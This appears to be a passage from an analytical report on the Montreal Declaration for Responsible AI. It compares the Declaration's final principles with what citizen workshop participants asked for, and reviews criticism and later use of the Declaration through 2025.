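Most of the Declaration's principle on democratic participation is about transparency, which has no principle of its own. People must be able to get a justification, in language they understand, for any AI decision that affects their life, quality of life or reputation. Participants at the hiring table had asked for nearly the same thing. The code that public authorities use to make decisions must be open to everyone unless misuse would pose a high risk of serious danger. This rule fits the justice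 tables' proposals for open-source code in the public sector, and the exception fits the warnings about hackers. Only the relevant authorities and stakeholders get access to private algorithms.

Gibert groups the questionnaire results under the seven old principles and adds the relevant new ones in brackets. He puts "publicité" beside both knowledge and democracy. The word here means openness to public scrutiny, and no final principle has that name. If "publicité" replaces democracy in his scheme, the new and surviving principles total ten. The drafters therefore probably had a principle of openness at a late stage and renamed it democratic participation.

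The final Declaration dropped knowledge as a separate principle, even though 21 of the 45 tables had given it priority. Its contents remained, mainly under autonomy, where one item calls for digital literacy and critical thinking, and the next forbids developing AI to spread lies or propaganda. Democracy, which the fewest tables had chosen, became the longest principle, with ten items. The drafters did not allot space according to how many tables chose each principle, which was sensible because the ranking was so unreliable.

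### The human final decision

The final Declaration includes the participants' demand for human control of final decisions under its responsibility principle, but in a narrower form. It requires a human to make the final decision when that decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, and only "where time and circumstance permit".

The first limit excludes little that participants cared about, since sentencing, hiring and medical diagnosis all affect a person's quality of life. The second could matter much more, because a short-staffed hospital or court could argue that it has no time for human decisions. Participants had hoped AI would help with the delays that staff shortages cause. This second limit may come from the questionnaire, where the summary of answers mentions decisions too urgent to wait for a human.

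The 62 items do not include the right of appeal to a human judge that participants had asked for. The rule on final decisions would make this right less necessary in most cases, but a defendant would need it most when the exception applied.

Another item states that if a reliable AI causes harm while being used as intended, it is not reasonable to blame the people involved in developing or using it. Participants at the justice tables had wanted someone to be accountable for any potential error. The meetup group had gone further in its brief, asking those responsible to answer for the results of AI development as well as work against its risks. Here the final text protects developers more than either group had suggested.

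### The unexpected principle of solidarity

Much of the solidarity principle's content is in the June results, although the organisers had not proposed the principle then and Dilhac told the committee that other documents did not contain one. Participants in every sector feared losing good relationships with doctors, teachers and other professionals, and the organisers classed this concern as one of well-being. The solidarity principle now protects patients' relationships with their families and carers, and opposes replacing people in work that depends on human relationships.

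The Declaration also discourages cruelty towards robots that look or behave like humans or animals, but the source of this item is less clear. The nearest concern in the June results came from participants discussing connected objects, but they asked whether society would come to care more about protecting objects than about protecting people.

### The recommendations

The university's launch release, *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018), lists eight recommendations, which are probably the headings for Dilhac's 35 recommendations. They include an independent organisation for public scrutiny, a certification policy and two measures on education, which all resemble common proposals from the workshops. None of the eight, as the release summarises them, explicitly calls for new legislation, although legal measures had been the largest category of workshop proposals.

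Work also became less prominent as a topic. In June the organisers had named three priority areas for recommendations: digital literacy, diversity and inclusion, and social transition. By December they had dropped social transition and added algorithmic governance and ecological transition. None of the eight headline recommendations resembles the insurance fund that the logistics table proposed for workers who need to retrain.

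### What influence can be shown?

A change can match what participants said without having been made because they said it. Even a change made for that reason might have happened without them.

Good evidence supports the first claim. The environmental principle, the split of the justice principle, explanations in plain language and the protection of human relationships all correspond to concerns the organisers recorded by June. The match is weaker for the final decision, and the right of appeal matches none of the recorded concerns.

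The second claim is plausible for several changes, but almost all the evidence comes from the team itself. Its members say that they drew on the consultation, and the June suggestions preceded the final text. In December, Dilhac and Abrassart changed the heading above those suggestions from issues that "could lead" to new principles or themes to issues that had "led to" them. But the text below still says that the concerns about justice "could" produce two new principles, and the list includes explicability, which never became a principle. The new heading is therefore weak evidence that the suggestions caused the changes.

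The drafters had other sources too. Between June and November 2018 the team met the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the president of the European Commission. From September it also took part in the work of the Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI. *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA* (Mondin and Chicoisne, 2018) compared the recommendations of seven reports, and Chicoisne was one of the drafters. The drafters could have taken a principle from any of these sources, or found support there for one that participants had raised.

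Some ideas in the final text may have started with the organisers. They had asked about autonomous weapons, and the text reserves the decision to kill for humans, as most questionnaire respondents would have wanted. They had also asked whether society should fight AI's capture of people's attention. Many respondents were sceptical or wanted more information, yet the autonomy principle warns against attention-capturing techniques.

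The environmental principle is the part of the final Declaration that the public most plausibly influenced. The draft had nothing on the environment, and both a workshop participant and a questionnaire respondent raised AI's own footprint, the respondent in answer to a general question about well-being. The organisers had asked whether an AI should manage a lake, a forest or the atmosphere, so they were already thinking of the environment, but as something AI might look after rather than damage. The public probably helped to change their view.

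Even here, the third claim has no direct support. The team had always planned to expand its draft, so the text would probably have grown even without the workshops. Dilhac and Abrassart also report that their guidelines converged with those of the European bodies, which had not relied on Montreal's workshops. To show that the workshops led to the additions, the team would have to publish its intermediate drafts or notes on why it added each principle. Dilhac and Abrassart describe the drafting only in general terms and do not trace individual items to a table, a brief or a meeting.

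The organisers' account of what participants wanted also changed between June and December. In the June summary, most participants held that the final decision must remain with a human, whatever the application. In the December summary of the workshop results, they held that it must do so "when fundamental interests are at stake". The June results were preliminary, so further analysis may have justified the change. But the change brings the participants' reported view closer to the narrower rule in the Declaration, so the June version is better to compare with the final text.

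## How the exercise was received, 2018 to 2026

Criticism began before the first workshop. On 25 November 2017, three weeks after the university presented its draft, Marie-Claude Goulet, a doctor who taught in its medical faculty, warned in the newspaper *Le Devoir* that technology was colonising life and putting people at its service. She named Bengio several times, and he published a reply a week later. In *L'éthique et l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), Jean-Claude Ravet, the editor of the Quebec magazine *Relations*, recounts the exchange and sides with Goulet. He complains that Bengio saw only good and bad practices, with the Declaration serving to distinguish them.

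Ravet called the project sensible but feared it would be "cosmetic" if it went no further than managing risks. He thought it might reassure the public without challenging a narrow, technical view of human beings that suits Silicon Valley and Wall Street. As Ravet understood him, Dilhac had said at the launch of the draft that the danger lay in how people use intelligent machines, not in the machines themselves. Ravet replied that several people who had helped create Facebook had recently said they regretted building tools that damage society.

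This is Ravet's best argument, because such harm can occur even when everyone uses a product as its designers intended. The final Declaration only partly answers it. Its warning against attention-capturing techniques concerns design, but the Declaration also states that it is not reasonable to blame anyone involved when a reliable AI causes harm in its intended use. Ravet's other argument is much weaker. He took the enthusiasm of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher he associates with the technological enhancement of humans, as a warning sign about the project, but Bostrom's enthusiasm is poor evidence of a flaw in it.

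### The organisers' replies

By June 2018 the organisers had heard similar objections from workshop participants and outside observers, and Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable answered some of them in that month's report.

Some critics asked whether the Declaration was a futile academic exercise in a field that already had too many manifestos. The organisers admitted that people often forget such reports as soon as they appear. They wanted to move the debate to where politicians and regulators make decisions, and to have a permanent institution continue the work. The plan was reasonable, but they could not carry it out alone because they had no power over legislators.

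Others asked whether writing principles for AI amounts to endorsing it, and why the team did not criticise AI instead. The organisers replied that deploring the effects of AI would neither stop innovation nor change its course, and they urged critics to support the deliberations by taking part. This reply assumes that AI will arrive whatever its critics do, which is the fatalism that participants at the logistics table had complained about. Criticism can also influence AI, by changing laws and research budgets.

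The organisers had a better answer to the related charge that they saw social questions as technical ones. They argued that a society cannot choose its aims by calculation alone. It cannot decide that way, for example, whether to use nuclear weapons to weaken an enemy country. In their view, people must decide together what they want from social life and then direct AI accordingly.

A third group doubted that public institutions could regulate a profitable technology, or would want to. The organisers conceded that history gave people grounds for this distrust, but offered no specific remedy beyond democratic participation. Some respondents to the online questionnaire shared this doubt. According to Gibert, one supported institutional control of AI only if governments served the majority rather than capital, and another wished the organisers "good luck getting China or Russia to follow along".

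### What the briefs said

Five of the fifteen or so written briefs welcomed the initiative and the chance to be heard. Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine criticised the process most sharply. They supported public consultation but asked whether this one served to legitimise a document that already existed. They feared that the seven draft principles had steered the debates, and argued that the public should have helped decide the Declaration's contents "from the very beginning". They warned that the final text might otherwise lack legitimacy. They also thought that democratic goodwill would achieve little unless governments regulated the industry.

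The charge that the workshops legitimised an existing document was too strong, because the final text differs considerably from the draft. The complaint about timing is better supported, since the organisers sorted participants' concerns under the draft's seven values and all nine drafters stayed on the team that wrote the final version.

Gibert, one of those drafters, had the awkward task of summarising criticism of his own work. He reported it fairly but interpreted it as a call for more democracy in AI, which "in a way" supported the draft's democracy principle. That misses the point, since Quintal and her colleagues were objecting to how the team had produced the principles.

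In his brief, Ravet questioned the idea that AI is a tool, which most workshop participants had accepted. He argued that a technology and its use are becoming harder to separate, and proposed a principle that AI must not treat humans as instruments or "crush life". But he agreed with the participants that humans must always have the last word.

The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, the province's professional body for engineers, was much more supportive. It noted that the well-being principle fitted its own code of ethics, which requires engineers to consider the effects of their work on people and the environment. Its requests were practical:

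- a way to disengage an AI system when it fails
- quick and transparent handling of complaints from people whom a system has harmed
- preparation for legal disputes over components made outside Canada
- an observatory to monitor AI

The order preferred flexible regulation. The Montréal AI Ethics Meetup, which had held its own working sessions on the draft, wanted firmer regulation. It called the Declaration an "important contribution" to international debate but did not think companies could be left to regulate themselves. It argued that companies would probably keep their algorithms secret to protect their intellectual property, so outsiders would have to regulate them.

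The group also found the democracy principle vague and pointed out that many people do not live in democracies. It suggested a principle of "public participation" instead, and the final text has one of "democratic participation". Despite these criticisms, the group remained on good terms with the project. Montréal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* lists the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which the group's organiser, Abhishek Gupta, founded. In McGill News' *Exploring the ethical implications of AI*, Dilhac praised Gupta as someone who acts while others talk.

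Another brief came from an evening of discussion at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), probably on 15 February 2018, the date Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI gives for a talk there by Gibert and Bengio. This brief welcomed the initiative too, but its economic proposals were among the most radical. It argued that when AI takes over a task, money that paid wages goes to shareholders, so inequality grows unless governments intervene. It therefore proposed breaking up the large technology monopolies, encouraging cooperatives, and seriously considering a guaranteed income funded by a tax on automation or capital.

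### Dilhac's defence in Parliament

After the launch, Dilhac defended the process in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. He explained why the team had consulted the public and criticised the industry. He said companies were important participants but "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts, or to write the laws that parliaments should draft. He called this attitude widespread and warned that it could undermine public trust.

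This partly answers Ravet's suspicion that the project served the industry's interests. But the division between experts and industry was less clear in Montreal than Dilhac's remark suggests. Facebook had named Pineau, one of the nine drafters, head of its new laboratory in the city before the team presented the draft.

Dilhac also compared the Montreal Declaration with the Declaration of Helsinki, a non-binding text on the ethics of medical research. The comparison is ambitious, because much of Helsinki's influence comes from the ethics committees and journals that require researchers to follow it. Dilhac said his team was working to turn the Montreal Declaration's principles into industrial standards and into human rights for a digital society, and hoped to consult citizens throughout Canada about those rights.

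### Press and academic assessments

Some coverage of the launch reproduced the university's account. The science news site Phys.org ran the university's announcement, *Developing AI in a responsible way*, and Mila's *Official launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has nearly the same text. Both present the Declaration as the result of more than a year of work and consultation, but neither assesses the consultation.

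Little academic work covers the Declaration, and even less covers the workshops. Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, looked for every published article on the Declaration and found six. Five came from the humanities and social sciences, one from computer science and none from legal scholars.

The closest thing to an independent study of the consultation is a sociology thesis at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique. In it, Senneville Robert compared the campaign around the Declaration with the one around Quayside, a planned smart-city district in Toronto, using twelve interviews with representatives of the two cities' AI sectors and a review of Quebec and Ontario newspapers. The thesis explains why people in Montreal's AI sector identified more strongly with "ethical and responsible" AI than their counterparts in Toronto. This helps show why the project happened in Montreal,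 but interviews with the sector's representatives cannot show how well the workshop participants deliberated.

Research on the sector's funding also bears on the project's independence. Colleret and Gingras (2020), in *L'intelligence artificielle au Québec*, argue that a small number of people and organisations had positioned themselves to control most taxpayer-funded AI initiatives. Bengio, who directed Mila, also helped write the Declaration. This overlap makes the demand for earlier public involvement more persuasive, though it does not show that he shaped the text in the sector's interest.

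Raso, a law professor at McGill, instead criticizes the Declaration as part of a movement in which technologists regulate themselves, which she compares to corporate social responsibility. In her view, it separates artificial from human intelligence too sharply, when government decisions come from software, officials and institutions working together. She also objects that it treats the harms of AI as future ones, although governments have long used algorithms to make decisions.

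Raso criticises the Declaration and similar texts, but the criticism also applies to some of the workshop scenarios. The parole story sets a judge against an algorithm, and all eighteen stories take place in 2025. But the organisers wrote in June 2018 that hospitals had used algorithms to sort emergency patients long before modern AI, and that the same questions of responsibility had arisen then. Raso acknowledges that the Declaration's designers have had some success in guiding lawmakers and officials.

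Mushkani, Berard and colleagues work at the Université de Montréal, which produced the Declaration. In *Co-Producing AI* (2025), they describe it and several other frameworks as largely aspirational, and object that these texts give responsibility to experts and organisations rather than to the people AI affects. "Aspirational" fits the Declaration but not another of their examples, the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law.

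Their remedy is to involve citizens at every stage of an AI system's life and give vetoes to the communities it affects. They developed it in four three-hour workshops in Montreal in 2024 with twenty researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. The 2018 library cafés were much more open to the general public. One participant in the 2024 workshops said that monthly meetings to keep people involved are possible only if the budget covers childcare and travel.

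### Was it "participation-washing"?

Critics use this term for consultation that looks inclusive but shares no real power. *From inclusion to illusion*, by Corsi, Melis and colleagues, proposes examining who has power, what the goals are, who takes part and where. The paper is conceptual and covers AI in general, not Montreal specifically, but its question about power is the most revealing one to ask about the 2018 workshops.

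The Institut du Nouveau Monde, which hosted the first workshop, uses a scale of public participation with five levels: information, consultation, dialogue, deliberation and shared decision-making (Nantel, 2025, *Participation publique dans les projets d'IA et de numérique*). It lists citizen cafés under dialogue. The Montreal tables arguably reached deliberation, because participants formulated proposals together. The scientific team chose the final principles, so the tables did not reach shared decision-making, although the organisers' term "co-construction" could easily suggest that they did.

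### Later use of the principles

By November 2021, 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed the Declaration, according to Abitbol (2021). The project's website later listed 306 organisations. These figures show support for the text, but not whether signatories changed how they develop or use AI.

Researchers at Obvia, a Quebec-based network that studies the social effects of AI, turned the Declaration's principles into 41 questions for teams that design or manage AI systems in *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021). Obvia published an English translation in October 2025. One question is whether humans ultimately make or validate the decisions that a system recommends. It omits the Declaration's exception for cases where time or circumstances do not permit this, which brings it closer to what the workshop participants wanted. But the project team answers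 the questions and must judge on behalf of its users.

Quebec's health ministry relied more on the Declaration's reputation. *Premières réflexions en intelligence artificielle responsable pour les non-spécialistes en intelligence artificielle* (Rogers and Oliveira, 2024) praises the Declaration's democratic character, which it credits partly to citizens of varied ages, professions and cultural backgrounds. The organisers published no figures on ethnic origin, so the claim about cultural backgrounds is hard to check. Rogers and Oliveira use this example to argue that administrative staff, health professionals and managers should also help to introduce AI. Their advice on how to do so comes mainly from a separate framework for teaching AI ethics.

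In 2024, the principles had still not been fully put into practice. In a study of the responsibility principle, Bretel (2024) argued that the relevant concepts needed clear legal definitions before anyone could apply them effectively. That June, an industry event included a talk on how to apply the Declaration (*Action IA*, 2024).

### Later use of the method

There is less evidence that others copied the workshops. The clearest continuation comes from two members of the original team, Abrassart and Martel, who spoke at an Obvia webinar in March 2025 about using stories of the future in public libraries to discuss AI's environmental effects. Martel was also working on a research project about these conversations. The project has the same setting as the 2018 workshops, and possibly the same method, but concentrates on a subject that the winter scenarios barely touched.

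Nantel's summary of the webinars cites the 2018 workshops as an example of public participation, alongside several newer projects that work differently. In 2022, for instance, the French city of Rennes set up a permanent council of thirty residents, chosen by lot, to advise it on digital technology. Montpellier chose forty residents by lot for a citizens' convention on AI, and their recommendations led to a city strategy and an ethics committee. Neither city relied on volunteers as Montreal had, and the participants in both advised a city government.

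Abrassart told the webinar that this kind of foresight is a detour through the future that helps people plan for the present, and that it is neither forecasting nor science fiction. By that standard, whether the 2018 scenarios helped people notice problems in time to act on them matters more than whether they were right about self-driving cars or digital twins. In August 2025, Nantel credited the scenarios with helping the debates and leading to recommendations, but did not compare them with how the year they imagined turned out.
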